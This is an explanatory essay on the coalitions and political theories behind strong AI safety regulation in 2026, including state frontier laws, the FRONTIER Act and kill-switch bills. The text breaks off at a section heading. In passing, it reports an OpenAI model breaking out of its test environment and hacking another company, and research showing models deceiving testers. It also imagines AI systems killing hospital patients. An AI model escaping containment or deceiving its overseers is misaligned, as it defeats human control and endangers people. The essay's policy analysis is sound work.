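# Which coalitions make strong AI safety regulation politically possible

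## What counts as strong AI safety regulation, and how its politics is studied

AI safety regulation consists of laws and rules meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Lawmakers worry, for example, that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack with little human direction, or escape its developer's control. Most of these laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted safety laws for these companies and the European Union had begun to enforce its AI Act, but the US Congress had passed nothing comparable.

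Strong AI safety regulation imposes binding, enforceable duties on frontier developers, such as mandatory testing, approval before release, or a government power to halt a model. The American laws fall short of this because they mostly require disclosure. People who study or campaign for strong regulation disagree about what makes it possible, especially about who has to support it. Comparing their answers requires separate scales for how strong a measure is and how far it gets in the political process.

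### Six rungs, from promises to halt orders

Voluntary commitments are the weakest measures. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered having the government review such models before release. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Participating companies give the government early access to their models. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

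The next, stricter level of regulation requires developers to publish a safety plan. According to the California State Assembly's summary, California's law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with their own plans for handling specified high-risk situations.

The third element is incident reporting. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give developers 72 hours to disclose a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

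The fourth rung is mandatory testing. Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large AI developers when its governor signed a law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own published standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A company that faithfully follows a weak plan could presumably pass. The audits also don't start until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A stronger requirement would have outsiders test the models themselves against standards written by a government. California's state government recommended roughly this in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but the recommendation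 is not binding.

The closest American example of approval before release, the fifth rung, is an unpublished draft bill. Stan (2026), summarising a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. This seems to fall a little short of the approval required for medicines, which stay off the market until a regulator approves them. The difference matters when a regulator is slow or understaffed, because models are released by default if it can only object, but held back if it must approve them.

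The strongest form of AI safety regulation is the power to halt a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced in July 2026, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. A developer that defied an order would risk a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. The European Commission's AI Office has had a similar power since August 2026 and can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

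Governments can sometimes block access to a model without a safety law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls put no lasting duty on any developer, so this case does not belong on the ladder.

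A single bill can occupy several rungs. The FRONTIER Act combines published plans, incident reports, outside audits and halt orders, but does not require approval before release. Which companies a bill covers and who writes the standard can matter as much as the rung. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most thorough check, continuous outside assessment of whether a company's safeguards are adequate, for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that the minimum was "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards set by government. A plan that a company writes for itself does not meet that minimum, even if the law requires the company to follow it.

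The ladder ranks regulation only by strength, so it doesn't settle how strong a law a legislature should pass. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

### How far a measure gets

"Politically possible" is a loose phrase, and people use it for anything from a friendly hearing to a law that lasts for decades. Four stages make it measurable:

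1. The measure reaches the agenda. A committee works on it, or the leaders of a chamber negotiate over it. Introduction alone is weak evidence, since any member can introduce a bill.
2. It gets a vote of a full chamber.
3. It becomes law.
4. It survives. The duty stays in force, and nobody repeals it or waters it down.

Researchers have good reason to study agenda-setting separately from the later stages of policymaking. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026), a literature review for the Brookings Institution, describes how an influential theory of agenda-setting did not explain why so many issues reach the agenda but never lead to policy. Later scholars split the process into two phases. In the first, a problem is matched with a proposal. In the second, politicians bargain over whether to adopt the proposal, and party numbers and veto power matter. Different people may dominate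 each phase, so a campaign can do well in the first and still fail in the second.

Congress in 2026 fits the description. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act is a borderline case even for stage one. House leaders referred it to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed it as pending there.

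The two scales are best used together, because a weak measure and a strong one with the same title can have very different outcomes. CSIS found that up to June 2026 the state bills close to what companies already did had become law, while the most demanding had failed. The result also depends on whether one counts bills or duties. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it before the law was final, so the act reached stage three as a bill but not as an audit duty. Counting duties is more informative about strong regulation, though it takes more work because one has to read successive versions of each text.

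It is too early to tell whether the newest laws will survive, because New York's and Illinois's do not take effect until January 1, 2027.

### One bill's passage

To explain most of the remaining terms, suppose a state legislator proposes a Model Testing Act that would require an independent laboratory to test every new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release.

The people interested in the bill largely know one another already. They include the staff of two committees, lobbyists for four AI companies, a few safety organisations, some university researchers and the governor's technology adviser. They have met at every hearing on AI for years. Together they form a policy subsystem, which is the set of officials, companies, groups and experts who regularly try to shape policy on one issue.

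The sponsor could have lobbied Congress or asked the state's attorney general to sue, but she chose the legislature. Each of these is a venue, an institution that makes decisions. Within the legislature, she would rather have the consumer protection committee than the commerce committee, whose members worry about driving companies away. Political scientists call this search for a friendlier venue "venue shopping", and Signé traces the idea to work by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones in 1991.

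She gets her committee, but its chair can still decline to schedule the bill. The bill must then get past the majority leader, who controls the floor, then the second chamber, and then the governor, who can veto it. These are veto points, stages at which one actor or a minority can stop a measure. If the bill has a 70 percent chance at each of the four, and the chances are independent, it has only a 24 percent chance of passing them all (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Real chances are not independent, since a popular bill does better everywhere, but the arithmetic helps explain why blocking is easier than passing. An actor can also block a bill without openly refusing it. Stan reported that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session for amending and voting on AI legislation before the August 2026 recess, saying that he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

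For months, hardly anyone outside the subsystem notices the Model Testing Act. It has low salience, meaning the public pays it little attention compared with other issues. A company lobbyist persuades the committee to change "an independent laboratory" to "a laboratory of the developer's choice", and no newspaper reports the change. Then an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers. Voters start to ask about the bill, and the committee restores the original wording. The publicity might instead have led the two parties to take opposite sides and kill the bill.

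Suppose the Model Testing Act passes after all, but a year later Congress enacts a federal AI law that forbids states to impose their own testing duties. The state act would lose its force even if no one in the state had changed their mind. This is called preemption, when a federal rule cancels or forbids state laws on the same matter. In June 2026, two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they sponsored the next month, would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A vote for a federal safety law can therefore also weaken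 state regulation, and whether the country ends up with stronger rules overall depends on how the federal law compares with the state laws it displaces.

### Shared beliefs or a shared bill

The invented Model Testing Act had two kinds of supporters. One kind, the safety organisations and several of the researchers, believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments rather than companies should decide what is safe. These are policy core beliefs, an actor's basic views about one policy area. People who share such beliefs and coordinate over years make up an advocacy coalition. These supporters were working together before the bill existed and will continue if it fails.

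A parents' association supports the act because the laboratory would also check chatbots for harm to children. A trade union supports it because testing would delay systems that replace its members. Neither has a view on catastrophe, but together with the safety organisations they form a cross-interest alliance, which is a set of groups with different aims that back the same measure.

A cross-interest alliance and an advocacy coalition would respond differently to a change in the bill. If the clause on children were deleted, the parents' association would lose its reason to stay, while groups united by a shared belief would keep going. In practice, nobody can run that test cleanly, and a list of supporters is weaker evidence than it appears. The groups that signed the September letter with ARI include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which work on catastrophic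 risk, but also Consumer Reports, which tests products, and the Institute for Family Studies, which works on marriage and family life. Their different missions suggest a cross-interest alliance, but they all signed the statement that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", the kind of belief that holds an advocacy coalition together. Only their conduct over several years, especially when a compromise suits some of them and not others, could show which kind of coalition they are.

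### Four answers and few cases

There are four rival explanations of when strong regulation passes and lasts. The first is that a sudden shift of attention, often after a shock, ends the control of insiders who had kept policy from changing. The second is that the decisive factor is a lasting coalition of people who share policy core beliefs, which gains the advantage over many years. The third is that groups with different interests must unite behind one measure because none is strong enough to win alone. The fourth is that experts and companies have to settle terms early, before the issue becomes prominent and positions harden.

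These answers cannot all be good general advice, because the first implies that campaigners should prepare for the moment of greatest public attention, while the fourth would have them try to finish before then.

It is hard to choose between these theories on the evidence, partly because there is so little of it. Only three American states have enacted frontier safety laws, and the three cases are not independent. CSIS points out that the same companies and many of the same experts and civil society groups shaped these laws and their European counterpart, and that state lawmakers coordinated with one another. When Illinois passes a law resembling California's, this may confirm a theory about coalitions, or it may only show that legislators copy each other.

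Older technologies offer more cases, but their histories mostly cover the laws that passed and seldom the bills that died in committee. Suppose that 50 safety bills follow accidents and 5 pass, while 10 bills come up in quiet times and 1 passes. A historian who studied only the six laws would find an accident behind five of them and might conclude that accidents produce regulation. Counting the 54 failed bills shows that the pass rate was 10 percent in both groups, so the accidents led to more bills but did not make each bill more likely to pass.

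Some researchers do include failed bills in their data. In *Making AI policy*, Grossmann (2025) interviewed the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, whose team had gathered 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, both adopted and unadopted. The team found that states were more likely to adopt AI policy under unified Democratic control and less likely to do so when unemployment or inflation rose. Parinandi called the study already dated. Its data end about when ChatGPT appeared, and its bills concern matters such as biased hiring software and investment in data centres, so it offers little evidence about duties on frontier developers.

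One criticism that Signé reviews is that John Kingdon's account of agenda-setting, the best known, is so flexible that scholars dispute whether it yields testable hypotheses or merely describes events afterwards. Any bill's passage or failure can be explained by saying that the moment was or was not ripe. Some later work has tried to fix this by naming indicators in advance, such as the strength of organised opposition or the cost of the proposal.

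Support for particular measures can change quickly. In an analysis that ran to June 2026, CSIS reasonably concluded that the "kill switch", a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, had lost support, since none of the newer state bills it examined contained one. The idea returned to the agenda within weeks. On July 23, days after an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require kill switches and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, as Roll Call reported. In November the Governor of California published recommendations for a state shutdown power. By early December neither proposal had become law.

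## First view: sudden shifts of attention open the way

The kill switch returned to the agenda only weeks after it had seemed finished. Punctuated-equilibrium theory tries to explain swings like this one. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, set it out in a 1991 article and a 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They argued that policy barely changes for years and then changes a lot in a short burst, or punctuation. If they are right, strong AI safety regulation would probably come quickly, once attention had shifted and insiders had lost control of the issue, rather than through a series of small steps.

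### How an issue escapes its insiders

The theory starts from the scarcity of attention. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to policy subsystems, which handle thousands of issues at once. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that subsystems change policy mostly in small steps negotiated by their regular participants. Large changes tend to come when an issue reaches the top of government and newcomers join the argument.

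A policy monopoly is a subsystem that one interest dominates. Its insiders control both the institutions that decide the issue and how people understand it. They share a policy image, a mixture of facts and feeling that is simple enough to tell the public, such as the idea that pesticides will end hunger. According to Cairney (2011), in the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium*, insiders also present their issue as dull or technical, so that outsiders lose interest or feel unqualified to speak.

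While the monopoly holds, pressure for change meets counter-pressure. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones compare this negative feedback to a thermostat that turns up the heat as the room cools. A reform bill alarms the industry, the industry lobbies, the committee makes a small concession, and policy ends up close to where it began.

Under positive feedback, one change makes the next more likely. Politicians talk about an issue because voters worry about it, and voters worry more because politicians are talking about it. This happened with American crime policy in the late 1960s. Press stories about crime, the share of Americans who named it as the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together while riots spread through the cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice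 doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues don't rank the three trends by importance, since each reinforced the others. Afterwards the three stopped moving together, and crime returned to the policy subsystem that normally handled it.

Baumgartner and Jones argue that whether attention to an issue surges in this way depends on how images and venues interact. An agriculture committee clearly has a claim on pesticides while the debate is about crop yields, but a health committee can claim them too once the debate turns to poisoned food. Its hearings then publicise the new image, which gives a court or a state legislature a reason to step in. The 1991 article called the end of this process "subsystem collapse". In a passage reproduced in Hudson's *Subsystem collapse*, Baumgartner and Jones define it as a change that lets interests "not generally supportive of the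 involved industry" intrude in critical ways, and they add that there are degrees of collapse.

Veto points make the bursts larger. Each one makes it harder to act, so governments put off responding to a problem until the pressure is strong enough to overcome the resistance, which political scientists call friction. Baumgartner and colleagues compare the result to a sandpile. Grains fall on it one at a time, and most cause a small slide or none, but occasionally a grain no heavier than the others brings down a large part of the pile. Similarly, the event just before a law passes may be only a minor part of why it passed.

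The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to a problem soon fades, often because people realise how much they would have to give up to solve it. But the offices and procedures that a government creates while attention is high can last for decades after it fades. An AI safety law that sets up a testing agency with its own staff would therefore presumably last longer than one whose enforcement depends on continuing public anger.

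### Measuring bursts with kurtosis

Researchers can test this view by measuring how much policies change from year to year. If a government responded smoothly to many independent signals, the yearly changes would roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If attention is scarce and institutions resist change, there should be more tiny and huge changes than in a normal distribution, and fewer moderate ones.

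Kurtosis is the usual measure of this shape. To calculate it, take each change's distance from the mean, raise it to the fourth power, average the results, and divide by the square of the variance:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean)⁴ ÷ variance²

The fourth power gives great weight to values far from the mean. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Distributions with a higher kurtosis, which have a tall peak and fat tails, are called "leptokurtic".

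Two invented agencies show why the more familiar statistics are not enough.

| | Ten yearly budget changes | Mean | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | five of +8%, five of −4% | 2 | 36 | 1 |
| Agency B | nine of 0%, one of +20% | 2 | 36 | about 8.1 |

The two agencies have the same average growth and the same variance. In Agency A, every change lies 6 points from the mean, so the average fourth power of the distances is 1,296, and dividing by the squared variance (36² = 1,296) gives 1. In Agency B, nine changes lie 2 points from the mean and one lies 18 points from it. The average fourth power is (9 × 16 + 104,976) ÷ 10 = 10,512, and dividing by 1,296 gives about 8.1, nearly all of it from the year with the 18-point change.

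Real budgets look much more like Agency B. Baumgartner and colleagues calculated the yearly change, after inflation, in the money Congress authorised for each of 60 categories of US federal programmes from 1947 to 2003. Cairney gives the main numbers. Of about 3,300 yearly changes, the most common was a rise of 4 percent. With a normal distribution, one would expect 15 to 20 extreme values, but 75 changes were increases of more than 160 percent. That is about one case in 44 in which a programme grew to over two and a half times its size in a single year.

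Jones and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found the same pattern outside the United States, in the budgets of many Western democracies, whatever their political system. Walgrave and Vliegenthart report in *Why are policy agendas punctuated* that researchers have also found bursts beyond budgets, in laws, bills, party platforms, parliamentary questions and protest demonstrations, in every country studied.

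Some separate evidence supports the role of friction. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found more friction at the later stages of policymaking than at the earlier ones in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A committee can hold a hearing on a new subject next month, but changing a national budget requires many more people to agree. Rising attention to AI should therefore lead to hearings and bills well before it leads to laws, and often it should lead to no laws at all.

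Researchers still disagree about which measure to use (Workman and Thomas, 2024). Kaplaner and Steinebach (2022), in *Why We Should Use the GINI Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, prefer the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, because they consider it more precise and easier to interpret. It runs from 0, when all changes are the same size, towards 1, when one year has all the change. For the ten changes, ignoring plus and minus signs, it is about 0.17 for Agency A and 0.9 for Agency B.

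A larger difficulty is that none of these statistics identifies a cause. Scarce attention would produce fat tails, but so might wars, recessions or changes of government. The same pattern appears in data ranging from budgets to street protests, which makes it weak evidence for any one mechanism. Duties on companies also differ from budgets, because a legislature can raise spending by 3 percent, but an audit requirement is hard to introduce in such small steps. The budget data make the theory plausible, but the claim that a new image and a new venue can defeat an established industry rests on case histories.

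### American nuclear power

The theory's leading case is civilian nuclear power in the United States. Baumgartner and Jones proposed to study it and seven other issues, including pesticides, tobacco and car safety, in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the outline for their book. They coded decades of entries in a magazine index and in the *New York Times*, and combined them with records of congressional activity, interest groups and share prices. They wrote that Americans were convinced in 1955 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter", and two decades later were just as convinced that it was dangerous.

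The early monopoly over atomic energy was unusually complete. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the programme, and a single joint committee of the House and Senate oversaw it. That committee dominated atomic energy from 1947 until the mid-1970s, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982), and many basic decisions were made in private and announced afterwards. The joint committee also influenced funding. In 1951, according to Power Magazine, the Senate gave three of its members seats on the Senate's appropriations committee for all atomic matters. The public image that supported the monopoly was one of cheap power, clean air, jobs and independence from imported oil.

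A burst of public attention can also build a policy monopoly, and public enthusiasm had created this one. Cairney calls this a "Downsian mobilisation", in which people get excited about a technology, the government commits to it, and the public then moves on and leaves the details to experts, many of them in the industry.

Opposition to nuclear power grew from the late 1960s. Environmentalists, local residents and some nuclear scientists raised questions about safety, first at public hearings on licences for new plants. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, and courts then applied it to licences that the Atomic Energy Commission had already granted. State and local governments used planning law to delay construction. More congressional committees took an interest, and their tone became more critical. By the 1970s critical press articles had begun to outnumber favourable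 ones.

Official documents show the same shift. According to the Department of Energy's *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, the debate in the 1950s was about how the government should encourage nuclear power, but by the 1970s it had moved to reactor safety, waste and the breeder, a new type of reactor. An official report from before the accident, reprinted by the American Nuclear Society in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 7*, noted that opponents were contesting more and more licences. It also mentioned private polls, commissioned by electricity companies, in which many people in their service areas did not oppose nuclear plants. If the polls were sound, the critics had gained a foothold in licensing without first winning over the public.

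Then, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry's decline had already begun. Cairney puts the last commissioning of a new American plant in 1977. Victor Gilinsky, a federal nuclear regulator at the time, argued in *The impact of Three Mile Island* (1980) that the accident hit an industry that was "already in serious trouble". Koomey (2013), in *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, concludes that the accident was not the main driver, since the industry already faced serious problems.

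According to Cairney, the accident fixed the new image in the public's mind. It also changed how the government regulated the remaining plants. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a thesis, argues that the accident pushed federal officials to reform the industry and did not undermine it. This is encouraging for AI safety, since most safety law aims to change how companies operate, not to close them.

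A paper published by Ifri, a French institute for international affairs, attributes the nuclear industry's difficulties largely to economics rather than politics. The two explanations overlap, because lawsuits and new safety requirements delay construction, which raises costs. But if high costs and weak demand caused most of the decline, critics overcame an industry that its own customers were already leaving. A profitable, fast-growing industry would presumably be harder to defeat, so the nuclear precedent makes campaigners' chances against the largest AI companies look somewhat better than they are.

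### Policy windows and focusing events

Baumgartner and Jones explain how an issue breaks open better than they explain why one proposal and not another passes when it does. Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic (2018), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, note that researchers in this tradition mostly borrow from John Kingdon when they need to explain what sets off a shift of attention. In a book of 1984, Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently of one another:

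- Problems: conditions that people have come to think the government should do something about.
- Solutions: proposals that experts and officials work on, often for years before there is any demand for them.
- Politics: elections, changes of leadership and the national mood.

A policy window opens when a problem, a proposal and favorable politics can be joined, and it usually closes soon. In the invented case of the Model Testing Act, the attack on the hospital supplied the problem and voters' questions made the politics favorable, but the sponsor could take advantage only because she already had a bill. If she had started drafting on the day of the attack, attention might have moved on before the committee saw a text. This is the practical reason to work on proposals that have no chance of passing when they are written.

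Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a shock more strictly, as a "focusing event". Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group of people, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. This last condition matters because it leaves insiders no time to agree on a reassuring explanation before everyone else hears the news. Three Mile Island meets the definition, but a gradual increase in fraud committed with AI does not. Neither does a laboratory finding that a model deceives its testers, because specialists read it first and it has hurt nobody.

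The definition leaves open whether a law follows, but it at least lets researchers identify the events without looking at what happened next. This partly answers the complaint that any bill's success can be explained in hindsight as good timing.

### The hope for a "warning shot"

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk have their own version of this theory. They expect a "warning shot", an AI disaster serious enough to alarm the public but small enough to recover from. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause frontier AI development, argues against this hope in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025), but first explains its appeal. A disaster would get past people's biases and denial. It would also create common knowledge, since everyone would know that everyone else had seen it, and nobody would have to be the first to raise an awkward subject.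 Finally, it would make the issue more salient. On this view, most people already distrust the AI industry and would accept a pause, but they care more about other issues. A disaster would win them over without years of petitions and difficult conversations.

Anyone who holds this hope also needs a reason to think that a small disaster will come before a large one. A commenter on Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern, who reports the usual argument that less capable models will try harmful things and fail many times before a more capable one succeeds.

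Elmore objects that an event persuades only people who already have a way to interpret it. Suppose, she writes, that an AI system controlling hospital equipment decides that intensive-care patients would be better off dead, and kills several thousand of them. The news would arrive one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the true cause, much of the public would have lost interest or would not believe it. The next such event would worry people less because they would have heard of something like it before.

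According to Elmore, a warning shot works only if people already know what evidence would confirm that AI is dangerous, they quickly recognise that evidence in the event, and the event points to a next step. ChatGPT met these conditions for Elmore, who changed careers because of it, but she had spent years forming a view of what a talking computer would mean. Her examples of failure come from the AI safety field. She says its members had agreed that everything should be shut down if a model showed deception in training. When an Anthropic experiment produced something of the kind, they argued about whether it counted.

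Gwern goes further and argues that the concept of a warning shot is circular. A warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because an event counts as one only if it convinces people of the danger. People who promise to take the risk seriously after a warning shot therefore haven't committed to being convinced by any particular event. When a weak model tries to deceive someone and fails, the attempt looks clumsy or even funny, and people easily take its failure as proof that there was no danger.

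Stefan Torges drew on political science in his reply to Elmore. He wrote that punctuated equilibrium and related ideas have reasonable support, and that warning shots fit them fairly well if understood as shocks or windows of opportunity. ChatGPT set off a flurry of policymaking, though he conceded that not much of it had lasted by June 2025. He did not accept the deception experiment as a counterexample because he did not think it was a shock, and Birkland's definition supports this view. But he agreed that using a window of opportunity takes a lot of groundwork, and was unsure what that groundwork should be.

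This leaves less disagreement than the title of Elmore's essay suggests. The history of nuclear power supports her on the order of events, since the hearings, the lawsuits and the critical press coverage all came before the accident, which then confirmed what many people had begun to suspect. Her evidence is otherwise thin, consisting mainly of an imagined disaster and her own reaction to a chatbot.

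Elmore and Kingdon still differ on who has to be prepared. Elmore wants a broad public that understands the danger. Kingdon's account requires only a finished proposal, a few officials willing to push it, and enough public concern to make opposition uncomfortable. The kill-switch bill of July 2026 doesn't settle the matter. Its sponsors were ready within days of the OpenAI breakout, as Kingdon's account would suggest, but the bill has not become law.

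### Neither the date nor the direction

Baumgartner and colleagues expect some burst to be under way somewhere in a government almost all the time, but they acknowledge that for any particular issue "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". Beyer and colleagues add that the literature is still somewhat vague about what shifts national leaders' attention.

The length of a burst is uncertain too. Campaigners against pesticides had dramatic events to point to in the late 1950s, when two large insect-eradication programmes failed and regulators banned the sale of a contaminated crop, but they still took about ten years to break the old arrangement. Cairney therefore warns against equating a punctuation with a single event. The warning is sensible, but it makes the theory less precise, because a burst that can last a decade is hard to distinguish from the slow work of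 an organised group of opponents.

For AI, the greater problem is that a sudden shift of attention can move policy the wrong way. Outsiders usually want to widen a conflict because they are losing it, but they may lose the wider one by more. Baumgartner and colleagues cite research on European immigration policy by the political scientist Virginie Guiraudon, who found that bringing the issue into electoral politics did not necessarily help immigrants. When groups defending immigrants' rights won in national courts, their opponents went to the European Union and weakened the effect of those victories. Another commenter under Elmore's essay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that about half of the United States responded to COVID-19 by no longer wanting to take vaccines. His figure is loose, but the pandemic was a shock by any definition, and it turned many people against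 a measure meant to protect them.

A serious cyberattack by an AI agent could persuade Congress to require companies to get approval before releasing a model. It could also persuade Congress that the country needs stronger models for its own defence, and that safety rules would slow the companies building them. The theory gives no reason to expect the first response rather than the second.

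## Second view: lasting coalitions of belief decide

According to the advocacy coalition framework, a shock leads to either stricter safety rules or stronger models, depending on which side already has the allies, evidence and offices to use it. The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the framework in the 1980s. They thought existing research neglected scientific information and covered too short a time, so they advised following an issue for ten years or more.

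Weible and Nohrstedt, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, describe policies as translations of the winning coalition's beliefs. If that is right, lasting regulation would require people who think governments should control frontier AI to become the dominant coalition. A strong law passed at a good moment before then would presumably be at risk once attention faded.

### Three layers of belief

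Nobody can study every proposal from scratch, so people in a policy subsystem sort new evidence by what they already believe. The framework divides these beliefs into three layers:

- Deep core beliefs are basic values that apply to every policy area, such as how far a person trusts markets or the state. They hardly ever change.
- Policy core beliefs, such as the view that governments should decide which AI models are safe, apply to one policy area and change slowly, often over a decade or more.
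- Secondary beliefs concern the means, such as whether a developer should have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident. They change most easily.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected people to give up secondary beliefs before admitting any weakness in their policy core beliefs. A safety organisation might therefore accept the longer deadline to save a bill, but it would resist a clause that let companies set their own safety standards. The concession on deadlines would not be a sign that the coalition was breaking up.

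Policy core beliefs can hold a coalition together because they are broad enough to matter in every fight over AI and specific enough for members to know which side to take. A shared faith in markets is too general, because it could lead one person to oppose all AI regulation and another to want developers to pay for any damage they cause. Agreement on reporting deadlines is too narrow to give people a reason to keep working together once the bill has passed.

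Shared beliefs also make cooperation easier, because allies who agree on the main points spend less time bargaining. Some members write joint plans, while others only exchange information or adjust what they do, so small groups can take part with little effort. In *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation*, Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 documents on how coalition members coordinate, chosen from more than 700, and found that trust and access to resources matter as well as shared beliefs.

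Fear of the other side strengthens these ties. People remember defeats better than victories, so they tend to think their opponents are more powerful and malicious than they really are. Sabatier and two colleagues named this the "devil shift" in 1987. A safety campaigner who has lost three votes may see a company's technical objection as sabotage, while the company's lobbyist may imagine a rich and secretive movement to stop AI. Both then work more closely with their allies and find it harder to compromise.

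The framework also predicts that leaders of groups that exist for a cause will have less freedom to change position than leaders of groups with a material interest. If so, a safety charity would find it harder than a trade association to accept a compromise. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also predicted that allies and opponents would stay much the same for about a decade, but Weible and Nohrstedt report that studies have found both stability and defection.

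### Four paths and the people in the middle

In this framework, a major change is a change in the policy core of a government programme. Replacing company-written safety plans with government approval would be major, while shortening a reporting deadline would be minor. Weible and Nohrstedt describe four paths to major change.

External shocks, such as an election, a recession or a war, come from outside the policy subsystem and can put new people in office or change what the public will accept. Internal shocks come from inside it and would include most of the AI disasters that people call "warning shots". People assign more blame after an internal shock, which threatens a dominant coalition because the failure happened under its rules.

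Learning usually changes policy more slowly, as experience changes what members of a coalition believe. Opponents are most likely to learn from each other when the conflict is moderate. If they barely disagree, neither side pays attention, and if they are fighting hard, each concentrates on refuting the other. It also helps if both accept the same data and meet in a respected professional forum. Because catastrophic AI risk has no accepted measure, the two sides will probably learn from each other mainly about details such as testing methods.

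Negotiated agreements usually need a "hurting stalemate", in which both coalitions find the present situation unacceptable and neither has another venue to try. American AI policy in late 2026 meets only the first of these conditions. Developers dislike the differences between state laws, and safety groups dislike the lack of a federal law. But developers can still ask Congress to preempt state laws, and safety groups can still go to state legislatures.

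Policy brokers can help with learning and negotiation. A broker mainly wants to keep conflict within acceptable limits and find a reasonable solution. Brokers might work on a committee's staff, at a university, or elsewhere. A technical report that persuades no one in either coalition can still affect policy if it convinces a broker.

### When a shock is necessary but not sufficient

The framework's best-known hypothesis is that a significant external shock is necessary, but not sufficient, for major policy change. A single major change without an external shock would refute the claim that shocks are necessary. Showing that shocks are not sufficient requires examples of shocks that led to no major change, which researchers seldom collect.

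A shock can fail to change policy if it doesn't shift enough resources from one coalition to another. The framework lists six resources: legal authority, public opinion, information, supporters who can be mobilised, money and skilful leadership. Suppose an attack on hospitals turns the public against AI developers, but the developers' allies still chair the committees. The challengers have gained public opinion without gaining legal authority, so their bill may not pass.

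By 2007 researchers had added the other paths, and Weible and Nohrstedt reworded the hypothesis to match. In their version, major change requires an external shock, an internal shock, learning, a negotiated agreement or some combination of these, and none of them guarantees it. The new wording is less informative because it is harder to refute. A critic would have to find a major law that passed without any shock, learning or negotiated agreement.

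Another hypothesis is that the core of a programme will not change significantly while the coalition that created it holds power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes the change. This hypothesis is more useful because it is easier to disprove. For AI, it implies that California's requirement to publish and follow a safety plan will survive as long as its backers control the state, unless Congress preempts it. If the same coalition voluntarily abandoned the requirement, the hypothesis would be wrong.

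### The record in 148 policy processes

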